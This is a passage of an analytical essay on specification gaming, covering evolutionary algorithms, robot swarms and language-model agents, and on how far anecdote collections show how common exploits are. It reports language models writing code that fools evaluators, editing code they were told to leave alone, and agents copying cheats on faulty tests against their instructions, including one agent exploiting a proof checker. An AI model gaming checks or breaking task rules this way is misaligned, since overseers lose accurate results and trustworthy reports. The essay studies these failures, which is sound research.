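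Before each run, a second AI system, the critique agent, checked the set-up for known kinds of exploit. It caught many common ones, and users found it helpful, but exploits still often appeared during the runs. Bäuerle and colleagues call them "notoriously hard to foresee" and acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well their tools work. Such a check changes what counts as an error, since a designer who ignores a warning about a known flaw has little excuse.

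Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for the process of working out what one wants. The mathematicians they interviewed often did not know exactly what they wanted until they had seen some results. If a user rules out a kind of solution only after seeing it, the original specification may have matched everything the user intended when writing it.

A misspecification can be deliberate. One user was looking for a small set of planes that sliced every edge of a shape. Counting only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance, so the user and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The user pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.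 The user and the team knew that the score would not exactly match the goal, and they had a good reason to accept that.

#### Two exploits in a memory-saving program

When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, and these can fill a lot of memory. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to look for a program that would choose which results to discard while harming the model's answers as little as possible.

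Two runs produced programs that kept all the stored results while appearing to discard 88% of them. They scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model that kept everything. The original code sorted the tokens by importance and kept the last k. A mutation had removed the short instruction that selected those k, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator tested the quality of the answers but not how much the program had kept.

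Poudel and colleagues added a check that the number of tokens kept matched the limit and now treat any violation as an invalid result rather than a low score. With the missing instruction restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.6 that the researchers' best method scored.

In a longer run, the same instruction disappeared from a part of the program that the language model was not supposed to change. Markers and a comment in the starting file showed which part the model could edit, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them. The researchers discarded the result and reported an earlier program from the same run. They recommend stating the restriction in the prompt and having the software reject edits that break it.

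The missing check on the number of tokens was an avoidable error. The program's whole purpose was to throw results away, and testing a program that kept everything would have exposed the gap at once. The second exploit is harder to blame on one person. Poudel and colleagues assumed that OpenEvolve would respect the markers, but its developers had not made it do so.

#### Whether the process is still intent-free

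A language model that has read a description of the task may well represent the designer's intent, whereas nothing in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm does. An evolutionary process that includes such a model is therefore not clearly free of intent. Whether a particular exploit involved a choice to evade the designer's intent is a separate question.

A random mutation could easily have deleted one short instruction, and selection would have favoured the result in the same way. A new kind of list that reports a false length takes several coordinated lines of code that are useful mainly for fooling an evaluator, so it is much less likely to be an accident. Even then, we cannot establish what the model was doing from the code alone. The reasoning it wrote beforehand would be better evidence, as in METR's tests of o3.

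More capable models may also exploit evaluators more often. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) asked two OpenAI models to fit 26 circles into a unit square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. A separate AI agent screened the models' programs for exploits. It flagged about 8% of the stronger model's programs in one set-up and 17% in another, but none of the weaker model's. At a rate of 8%, the weaker model's 100 or so programs per run would have included about eight exploits.

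The screening agent ran on the weaker model and might have missed some exploits, but runs without screening showed the same pattern. The stronger model's programs recorded scores above ten billion, when the best valid score was about 2.636. Since no circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, a check that rejected any sum of radii over 13 would have caught them. The study covers a single problem with two runs per condition. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model being better at writing code that exploits weaknesses. This explanation does not require the stronger model to be more willing to exploit them.

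This weakens the claim that the algorithm only did what it was told. AlphaEvolve receives two sets of instructions, the description in words and the score, and an exploit raises the score by violating the description. If a human assistant read the description and then handed in a list with a fake length, most people would blame the assistant.

It is unclear whether blaming a language model makes sense, but some of the responsibility can shift to the people who trained it or wrote the search software. The designer of the evaluator still bears a large share, because the search keeps whatever scores highest, however well the model understands the description, and the designer chose to select by score alone. A designer who picks a model with an expert's knowledge of programming tricks should also expect it to use some of them.

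### Gaming without error, and error without gaming

"Specification gaming" describes a result, while "designer error" describes one possible cause of it. Both terms fit the memory-saving program that kept every token.

Specification gaming and designer error can each occur without the other. The network that exploited the bug in Q\*bert gamed its specification, but it would be harsh to call this an error by the researchers, since even the game's original developers did not know about the bug. By contrast, several of the driving rewards ranked a crash above staying parked, which was an error whether or not any car exploited it. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of the trained cars, perhaps because the designers had kept adjusting the rewards until the driving looked acceptable.

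Knox and colleagues are therefore right that the algorithm does not deserve the blame, but "gaming" can still be an accurate description of what happened. Their preferred word, "loophole", has the advantage of pointing to the rule that needs fixing.

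## Whether a group's exploit differs from an individual's

In most of the cases so far, the program scored each candidate separately. Engineers also evolve controllers for swarms, groups of simple robots that have no leader and respond only to what is near them. With a swarm, the designer must choose whether the program scores and copies individual robots or whole groups. Biologists call this the level of selection. It is as much a part of the specification as the scoring formula, so a designer can get it wrong too.

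### One controller on every robot

Swarms are hard to program by hand because the designer wants a certain behaviour from the group but has to write the controller that runs on each robot. To make ten boats spread out over a bay, for example, the designer has to write rules for a single boat, such as how to turn when another comes close. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) point out in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* that no general method exists for turning a desired group behaviour into such rules. An evolutionary program avoids this problem by trying controllers, scoring what the whole group does with each one, and keeping those whose groups do best.

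Van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing*, wanted simulated robots to move towards higher values of something they could sense, such as light. Each robot sensed the brightness only where it stood, along with the distance and heading of its nearest neighbour in each of four directions. It had no memory in which to compare one reading with the next, so a lone robot could not tell which way to go. All the robots ran the same neural network, in which evolution could adjust 18 numbers, and the swarm received one score:

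F = (1 / (G_max × T)) × Σₜ [ (1/N) × Σₙ Gₙ(t) ]

Gₙ(t) is the brightness at robot n at time t, N is the number of robots, T is the length of the test, and G_max is the greatest brightness in the arena. A swarm that spent the whole test at the brightest point would score 1.

A homogeneous swarm like this one, in which every robot runs the same controller, is the best case for the view that a group's exploits are no different from an individual's. The search compares sets of 18 numbers, not individual robots. The ten identical robots therefore count as a single candidate, much as one of Sims's creatures did with its several limbs. An experimenter can trace a suspicious score through the measure, the test, the simulator and the code in the same way for the swarm as for the creature.

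The swarm's robots surprised their designers by moving together, although the score rewarded brightness whether they reached it as a group or separately. Moving together let them solve a task that none of them could solve alone, so the designers had good reason to accept it.

Evolved swarm controllers can also work outside a simulator. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (Duarte, Costa and colleagues, 2015) describes controllers evolved for tasks such as spreading out, clustering and monitoring an area, then run on up to ten small boats in open water. The boats did about as well as in simulation. The team had added noise to the simulated sensors and motors to make it harder for evolution to exploit the simulator. They had also varied the number of boats from five to ten, because a controller evolved with a fixed number might have come to rely on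 it, as the step counter relied on trails of a fixed length.

Even in a homogeneous swarm, though, a group score doesn't show how performance varies between robots. An average brightness of 0.5 could mean that every robot is in half-light, or that half are at the brightest point and the rest are in the dark. Robots with identical controllers can split this way because they start in different places and receive different inputs. For example, a designer who needs every boat in a swarm to return home should score the worst-placed boat instead of the average. This is still an ordinary fault in the measure, but it can arise only with a group.

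### Exploits that pay only jointly

A group's exploit might be an individual's exploit repeated many times, or it might work only if several robots take part. To tell these cases apart, let F(k) be the group's score when k of its N robots run the exploiting controller and the rest behave as the designer intended. F(0) is the score of the intended swarm, and F(N) is the score when every robot runs the exploiting controller.

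If F(1) is higher than F(0), one robot is enough to raise the score, and the group only adds more robots doing the same thing. If F(1) is no higher than F(0) but F(N) is, the exploit raises the score only when several robots use it together.

In an invented example, four robots start side by side in a large room, and the designer wants them to find a gas leak and gather there. The program gives the group one point for every second of a 100-second test in which all four are within a metre of one another. If the robots search as intended, they separate at once and take 60 seconds to find the leak and gather, so they score 40 points. The exploiting controller keeps them where they started, which scores all 100.

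| Robots that never move (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group score F(k) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A single robot that stays behind ruins the score because the other three gather without it, but if all four stay behind, they get full marks without finding the leak. An engineer who tested a controller that stays behind on only one robot would conclude that the scoring rule penalizes this behavior.

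A homogeneous swarm avoids that penalty because the program copies each new controller to all four robots, so a single mutation can take the group from F(0) to F(4). In a mixed swarm, a mutation changes only one robot, and its group scores zero. Suppose the program draws groups at random from a large population in which a share p of the robots never move, and copies all the members of high-scoring groups. A robot that never moves has three companions like itself with probability p³, so its group scores 100p³ on average. A searching robot's group scores 40(1 − p)³ on average. The two averages are equal when p is about 0.42, and below that share selection makes the exploit rarer.

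The same barrier also hinders useful cooperation that is rewarded only if every member of the group takes part. Designers who use identical controllers remove the barrier to both good joint solutions and joint exploits.

F(k) describes only the score, so whether a behaviour is an exploit still depends on whether the designer would reject it. Computing F(k) also requires a controller that behaves as intended. People often use evolution because they lack such a controller, so they may have to write a rough one by hand.

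An exploit can also raise everyone's score without spreading. In GenProg, when one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, its peers received perfect scores too. If we treat the whole population as the group, F(1) was already the maximum score. Yet the program that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others, because selection could not distinguish between perfect scores.

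### Robots with lights, food and poison

The members of a homogeneous swarm cannot outcompete one another because they all carry the same controller. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied both the relatedness of robots and the level of selection to find out what happens when robots can outcompete one another.

Ten simulated robots shared an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the paper disc underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but attracting other robots could, because only eight fit around the food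 and they sometimes pushed one another away.

Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The program selected either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, whichever colony they came from, or all 200 robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, starting from random controllers. They also ran control experiments with the blue lights disabled.

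| | Program selects whole colonies | Program selects individual robots |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights |
| Unrelated robots | Useful signals; colonies do better than without lights | Misleading signals; colonies do worse than without lights |

In 12 of the 20 runs with clones and colony selection, the robots evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both signaling systems are honest in the sense that robots do better by responding to the light in the evolved way.

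Biologists have a standard rule for when costly help of this kind can spread. If helping costs the helper c and gives others a benefit b, selection on individuals favours it when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. For clones r is 1, so a signal can spread if it helps the others more than it harms the signaller. For unrelated robots r is 0, and individual selection does not reward costly help at all. Colony selection can reward it anyway, since every robot in a well-fed colony gets copied, including the ones that gave up a place at the food.

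Unrelated robots under individual selection tended to emit blue light far from the food rather than stay dark, yet in 17 of the 20 runs robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest how this could have happened. Early robots flashed at random, but as they became better at finding food they gathered around it, so most of the blue light came from there. Robots that approached blue light then found food sooner. Once this response was common, a robot that lit up elsewhere drew competitors away from the food.

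In a separate experiment that forced the robots to flash at random, they evolved to approach blue light, which supports the first part of the account. The attraction also weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if the signal had become unreliable. Lehman and colleagues tell a more pointed version in which the robots signal at the poison, but the original finding was that they signalled far from the food.

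The answer under F(k) is clear here because false signals lower the colony's score. Suppose a false light raises the signaller's score by two points and lowers the score of each of its nine companions by one. The colony loses seven points, so colony selection would work against the behaviour, but individual selection would favour it because the signaller gains. The robots' 30 connection weights don't have to represent a lie for this to happen, just as Ofria's organisms didn't have to know they were playing dead.

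#### Hiding the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They first made the robots flash at random half the time and confirmed that crowding alone made the area around the food brighter, so the robots gave away the food's position without any evolved signal.

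Mitri and colleagues then let the flashing evolve. They measured how well the direction of blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 as robots gathered at the food, then fell sharply until about generation 46 as robots evolved to switch off their lights, especially near the food.

But the information never fell to zero. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. As the light becomes less informative, other robots respond to it less, so a robot that lights up near the food attracts fewer competitors and loses less. Selection against lighting up there then becomes too weak to remove the mutations that keep restoring it.

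To check the role of mutation, the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. Robots at the food then lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%, but their light was as good a guide to the food as before, because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better and more of them were at the food.

Lehman and colleagues add that some robots kept their lights on and hid them by driving behind the food source. Their paper cites a personal communication for this, so it is weaker evidence than the measured decline in flashing.

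### Whose objective the group exploited

The false signals look like an exploit, but the experimenters had not asked for honest ones. They wanted to know when communication evolves and what form it takes, and the deception was one of their findings. The robots were scored on collecting food and they did collect it, so the experimenters had no reason to reject the result.

For an engineer who used the same set-up to build a well-fed colony, however, the exploit would come from a misspecified level of selection. The score would be sound for each robot, but the program would credit individual robots instead of the colony. The engineer could fix this by using clones or selecting whole colonies. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) makes the general point that the more closely each robot's interest aligns with the group's welfare, the better the swarm performs on the user's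 objective.

The repair can lower performance. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest of the four combinations, probably because a good colony may contain poor robots, which the program copies along with the rest. Clones avoid this problem because every member of a colony is equally worth copying, and clones under colony selection scored highest.

These colonies also have a victim, the robot that follows a blue light to the wrong place. In biology, "exploitation" often means gaining at another organism's expense in this way, which requires no designer. Tierra, the virtual world of self-copying programs, produced a clear case. Lehman and colleagues describe social programs that ran partly on their own code and partly on that of identical neighbours, which benefited both. Cheaters then evolved that captured the cooperators' processors as these passed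 from one program to another. Like Tierra's parasites, the cheaters took advantage of other programs but did not exploit a specification.

Selection on real animals can produce a similar confusion. Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles and chose which groups would found the next generation by their size. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles, and those selected for small size averaged 20.

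Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species, and this cannibalism can keep a group small just as well as restrained breeding can. Some biologists had argued that animals might limit their own breeding for the good of the group, and a reader who shared that idea might expect to find such restraint in the small groups. But Wade had specified and needed only low numbers, which he got, so cannibalism was not an exploit in his experiment. It would be an exploit only for someone who had wanted restraint and used group size to measure it.

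Cannibalism also needs no cooperation. If the score rewards small groups, a single beetle that eats eggs improves it, so F(1) is higher than F(0). Selecting for large groups is harder, because eating eggs shrinks the group but can benefit the beetle that does it. Selection between groups then opposes selection within them, as it did among the robots with lights.

### Scores that trap the search

Gomes and colleagues call a fitness function "deceptive" when it leads the search away from the best solution, typically because it doesn't reward the intermediate steps. Swarm researchers use the word in this sense, which is quite different from sending false signals. The search then settles on a mediocre solution, as it did with the Seaquest player that kept shooting until its oxygen ran out. Unlike an exploit, such a solution scores poorly compared with what is possible, so it falls short by both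 the fitness function and the designer's judgment.

One of Gomes and colleagues' tasks shows how easily a swarm can get trapped. Several robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one at a time. Suppose the score is the number of robots still running at the end. If all of them rush to the station and the winner never leaves, one robot survives. A mutation that makes robots leave early may reduce the score to zero unless they also evolve to take turns, so selection removes the first step towards sharing.

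Some of Floreano and colleagues' robots also got stuck with an inferior solution. With clones and colony selection, lighting up at the food earned an average of about 260 points, while lighting up at the poison earned about 197. No run switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because a robot that began to signal at the food would have sent away companions that had evolved to avoid blue light. In the two other combinations with useful signals, the robots used the poison signal less consistently, and four runs switched. Although the poison signal earned less, it still helped the colony, and few people would call it gaming.

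Novelty search is one remedy for traps. Instead of rewarding progress towards a goal, the program rewards a controller for behaving differently from those it has already tried. Gomes and colleagues describe each swarm's behaviour x with a list of numbers and score its novelty as

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours found so far and dist is the difference between two behaviours. (This k has nothing to do with the number of exploiting robots.) A swarm that does something familiar scores low, even if it does it well. Gomes and colleagues found that deception did not affect this search, and that its solutions were about as good as those of an ordinary fitness function even where there was no trap.

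However, this does not protect the designer from exploits. Someone still has to choose a controller from the final collection, and if they use a faulty score, they can end up choosing an exploit. Novelty is also a specification, and a swarm can satisfy it by behaving differently in useless ways. Gomes and colleagues warn that an overly detailed description of behaviour can lead the search towards such behaviours.

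Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, also avoid a task-specific score, because such scores can lead to unwanted behaviour if they are not accurate enough. Each robot in their homogeneous swarms has one network that chooses its actions and another that predicts what its sensors will register next. The fitness function rewards only accurate prediction:

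F = (1 / (T × N × R)) × Σ ( 1 − |p − s| )

Here p is the predicted sensor value, s is the actual value, and the sum covers all T time steps, N robots and R sensors. Swarm behaviour emerges as a by-product because robots that form regular arrangements are easier to predict.

A critic could object that a robot can avoid surprise most easily by sitting in a dark room. Kaiser and Hamann reply that the other members of a swarm keep changing a robot's surroundings, which can lead it to behave more actively. But in a sparse swarm, a network can score well by always predicting an empty square. With 100 robots scattered at random over a 30 by 30 grid, each sensor has about an 11% chance of detecting a neighbour, so this network would score about 0.89.

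Whether that would be an exploit depends on what the researcher wanted. Almost any result is acceptable if the aim is to see what a general drive produces. But if the researcher wants a particular pattern, the fitness function does not specify it, and Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that this kind of search is not guaranteed to find a desired behaviour.

### Few documented cases

This leaves very few published examples of a swarm that exploited a group score. Lehman and colleagues present 32 anecdotes. They attribute some of these to misspecified fitness functions, but none of those involves a group scored as a whole. They classify the robots with lights as a solution that exceeded expectations, and Tierra's cheaters as a parallel with biology.

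Swarm exploits may be rare, or researchers may seldom report them. A joint exploit could be harder to recognise than a tower that falls over, because an observer has to watch many robots at once and may mistake an odd pattern for emergent cooperation. The gas-leak example shows that an exploit can be rewarded only when robots act together, but the published cases don't show how often such exploits evolve.

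### Agents that copy one another

Much more evidence exists for groups of language-model agents, where exploits can spread without evolution. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

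When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models varied widely. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the file contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the file contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

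In live teams, the first cheat and the later ones could all have happened because the problem was easy to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out by planting the same cheat in the file and changing only what surrounded it. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the rate after three rounds was 12%.

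Each agent received its own verdict, and a single cheat was enough to pass. If the group's score is the number of accepted solutions, each cheat adds one, so F(1), the score with one cheat, is higher than F(0), the score with none. The exploit is therefore an individual one under the F(k) test. The group affected how many agents used it.

#### Why this is not evolution

The spread of cheating through a network resembles the spread of a mutation, but here the agents read about a cheat in a file and wrote their own version of it. The models' weights stayed fixed, and no program copied the agents that scored best or altered them at random. One could call this cultural evolution, since ideas passed between agents and some were more likely to be copied, but that is a much looser sense of "evolution".

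The difference affects how long an exploit lasts. An evolved robot's exploit is in its controller, so the robot takes it to every new test. In Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

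The process also involved some intent. The agents could read what the designer wanted in their instructions. Some of those that cheated wrote that the team's records suggested the approach was acceptable, so they were weighing whether it was allowed. A model's written reasoning can leave out its real reasons, but changing the label on an identical cheat also changed how often agents copied it, so permission seems to have mattered.

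The file also influenced agents by showing them a method that worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In an ordinary evolving swarm, a warning or rejection label would matter only if it changed the score.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but agents can also find one on their own. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, alerted their peers and filed complaints. A July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, added to concern about AI agents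 outside such experiments.

### When a group can be called a gamer

Okasha's standard for treating an organism as an agent is that its traits work together towards a single goal, and this standard can also be applied to groups. Ten cloned robots selected as a colony meet it fairly well. Lighting up at the food, approaching blue light and staying to feed all raise the colony's score, and no robot can gain by undermining another. It is reasonable to say that such a colony signals in order to feed.

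The unrelated robots under individual selection do not meet this standard. One robot's light hindered another's search for food, so the colony's members had no shared purpose. Saying that "the swarm deceived itself" would hide that some robots gained and others lost.

Selecting a group as a whole does not guarantee unity either. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* mentions that researchers have selected whole aquatic ecosystems for the acidity of their water. A pond can meet that criterion while its species compete with and eat one another.

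Where a swarm does have unity of purpose, it can make sense to attribute an exploit to the swarm rather than to its members. In the invented gas-leak example, no single robot satisfies the scoring rule by staying still, but four identical robots together do. If gaming refers only to the outcome, "the swarm gamed its specification" is then more accurate than "each robot gamed it". In the stricter sense, gaming requires understanding a rule and choosing to get round it. The swarm does this no more than a single evolved robot does, because none of its parts represents what the designer wanted.

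Teams of language-model agents have the opposite combination. Their members can represent the rule, but the teams in these experiments showed little unity, since some agents cheated while others posted warnings or filed complaints. The cheating did not depend on persuasion either. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 53 of 84 did so when the cheater also recommended it in the team's chat. Individual agents in Vaid's teams gamed their own tests after seeing that others had done so. The case for calling a team itself a gamer would be much stronger if its members agreed on an exploit and divided the work.

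## What a collection of anecdotes can establish

The doubt about how often swarms produce exploits applies to all exploits, because most of the famous cases became public through collections of stories. The conclusions a reader can draw from a collection depend on who contributed, who chose the stories, and which cases nobody thought to send in.

### Making the two main collections

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, from the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories come from the people who ran the experiments.

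The collection covers surprises in general, not only exploits. Its 32 anecdotes are grouped under 27 headings, 11 of which belong to the categories for misspecified fitness functions and unknown bugs. The other 16 include stories such as one about a record label that released evolved dance music without saying where it came from.

Victoria Krakovna started the other main collection in April 2018 with a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The collection covers evolution, reinforcement learning and other kinds of AI. Krakovna merged several existing lists into a spreadsheet of 30 examples and invited readers to submit more through an online form. She checks whether each submission fits the definition of specification gaming and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising.

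The list had about 60 examples by April 2020. Krakovna later put the number at over 70, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She noted at one point that a burst of attention had brought in new submissions. The list therefore grows partly because people hear about it, and its growth doesn't show that exploits became more frequent.

### Three claims that need different evidence

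People who cite these collections may mean that exploits happen, that they are common, or that they have a particular cause.

One well-documented case is enough to show that exploits happen. Sims's falling towers are one such case, since anyone can watch the video. Showing that exploits are common also requires knowing how many runs produced none, which neither collection records.

A single story can establish what caused its exploit if the experimenter changed one thing and the exploit went away, as when Ellefsen's team randomised the order of food and poison. But a general claim about causes needs more than a collection of such stories. Lehman and colleagues suggest that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than doing what the designer wanted. The towers and many of the other cases fit this idea well.

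However, the stories would look much the same if simplicity made no difference. If nine out of ten loopholes were easy to exploit, and evolution were equally likely to find any of them, nine out of ten stories would feature an easy one. To test whether simplicity matters, researchers would also need to know about the easy loopholes that evolution missed, which people don't submit anecdotes about.

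### Why 32 stories fit almost any rate

The number of stories in a collection depends on three quantities:

expected stories = N × e × q

N is the number of evolutionary runs, e is the share of runs that produce an exploit, and q is the chance that an exploit ends up in the collection. For that to happen, someone has to notice the exploit, remember it, see the call for submissions and send in the story, and the editors have to choose it.

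Nobody knows N. Suppose it is 100,000 and, to be generous, count all 32 anecdotes as exploits. Each row of this table then predicts exactly 32 stories:

| Share of runs with an exploit (e) | Number of exploits | Chance that each is reported and printed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.064% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.64% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 6.4% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 64% |

The exploit rate in the top row is a thousand times the rate in the bottom row. A 64% chance of being reported may seem too high, since the editors alone turned down most submissions, but the other rows are all believable.

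The stories set a minimum for e but no maximum. Since q cannot be more than 1, e must be at least 32/N, which here is 0.032%. If the true number of runs is larger, this minimum is lower.

Exploits can also be rare among runs but common among projects. If 1% of runs produce an exploit and a project consists of 100 independent runs, the chance that the project has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most researchers would then have an anecdote to report, even though 99% of runs were clean. In practice, the runs in a project often share the same flaw, so the exploits would be concentrated in fewer projects.

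### "Common, rather than a rare exception"

Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". Krakovna and colleagues also write that specification gaming is common, and mention their collection of about 60 examples in the same sentence. The number of examples in either collection cannot by itself support a claim about frequency.

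A better argument from Lehman and colleagues is that such stories normally go unpublished. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a journal. An exploit is usually irrelevant to the research question, so the researchers fix the bug and move on. By convention, papers also describe only the final, successful experiments.

If this is right, only a small share of exploits normally gets published, so a given number of published stories implies many more exploits. But the call for anecdotes was meant to raise that share by asking for these stories and offering co-authorship in return. It would help to know how many people read the call and had nothing to send.

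Lehman and colleagues also write that experienced researchers in the field all know about the phenomenon. This is better evidence of its frequency than the number of anecdotes, because people who have run many experiments also remember the uneventful ones. But Lehman and colleagues had each contributed a surprising story, so they may not be typical researchers.

Even if surprise is common, exploits might not be. Lehman and colleagues think that evolution most often surprises people by selecting for something they did not intend. Yet only five of their 27 headings are in the category for misspecified fitness functions, fewer than in any of the other three. They may have chosen stories for variety, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it shows that the make-up of a "greatest hits" collection is weak evidence of frequency.

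Most people who work with evolutionary algorithms for long enough probably encounter an exploit. The share of runs that produce one is unknown and probably varies greatly between tasks.

Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. They acknowledge that this would still rely on self-reports, and suggest that a more expensive study could compare these with physiological signals recorded while people work. A survey would at least include people with nothing to report, if they replied. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers answer and 160 of them have seen an exploit. That is 80% of those who answered, but the figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16% to 96%.

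A survey about surprise could also miss exploits that no longer surprise anyone. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, so their surprise may fade while the exploits continue. Picking runs at random from an archive and inspecting the winners would be more direct. The circle-packing experiments with language models came close to this by using a screening agent to check the programs for exploits, but the rates it found apply only to that problem and those models.

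### Checking the stories

Lehman and colleagues accept that arguments based on oral tradition are weak, and give this as a reason for collecting the stories from the original scientists. They describe the collection as fact-checked but do not explain how they checked it. Many of the stories are also supported by a published paper or a video. Others depend on someone's word, such as the story of the carbon atoms that all ended up in the same place, for which Lehman and colleagues cite no separate paper.

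First-hand accounts can still be wrong in their details. The collection's versions of the step counter, the robots' misleading lights and the Q\*bert player that jumped off the pyramid all differ from the original papers. None of these discrepancies casts doubt on whether the behaviour happened, but the one about Q\*bert leaves its cause uncertain.

The collections also overlap, so adding their totals would count many exploits twice. At least 15 entries on Krakovna's list describe cases that are in Lehman and colleagues' collection. Three of these, the two Q\*bert exploits and Thompson's circuit, look like independent reports because they reached her list through other people.

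Collections also have no standard for what counts as one anecdote. Sims's creatures have three entries on Krakovna's list, for falling, twitching and clapping their body parts together, while Lehman and colleagues put three different GenProg exploits under one heading.

The quality of the sources varies as well. One popular example, a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back, comes from a social media post. Alex Irpan, who works on reinforcement learning, passed on three stories about badly chosen rewards, including one about a simulated hand that threw a hammer at a nail. He warned that the stories were second-hand and that he had seen no videos.

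### The tanks that nobody can find

A much older story shows what can happen without a first-hand source. The US Army is said to have trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but failed on new ones. The tank photographs turned out to have all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. It learned from labelled photographs, not by evolution, but as in the case of the food and poison that always alternated, it relied on a pattern the researchers hadn't intended.

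The writer Gwern Branwen tried for years to find the original source of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists the many versions he found instead, which differ in almost every detail. The research takes place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some versions the tank photographs are the sunny ones, and in another the two rolls of film were developed differently. Citations lead back no further than recent books. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus helped to spread the story in 1992 through a co-written article that called it a legend and a book that did not.

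The tank story may have begun as a question at a talk. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he was its source. He recalled attending a talk about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He said there that one picture had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim.

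Fredkin did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen suspects that the talk was about an early 1960s project that used aerial photographs. According to one of its researchers, the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related study by the same group removed differences in overall brightness from its images, so the suspected fault may not have been possible. This reconstruction is partly guesswork and does not rule out some other forgotten project. But the dozens of retellings may all descend from one remark, so they can't be counted as independent evidence.

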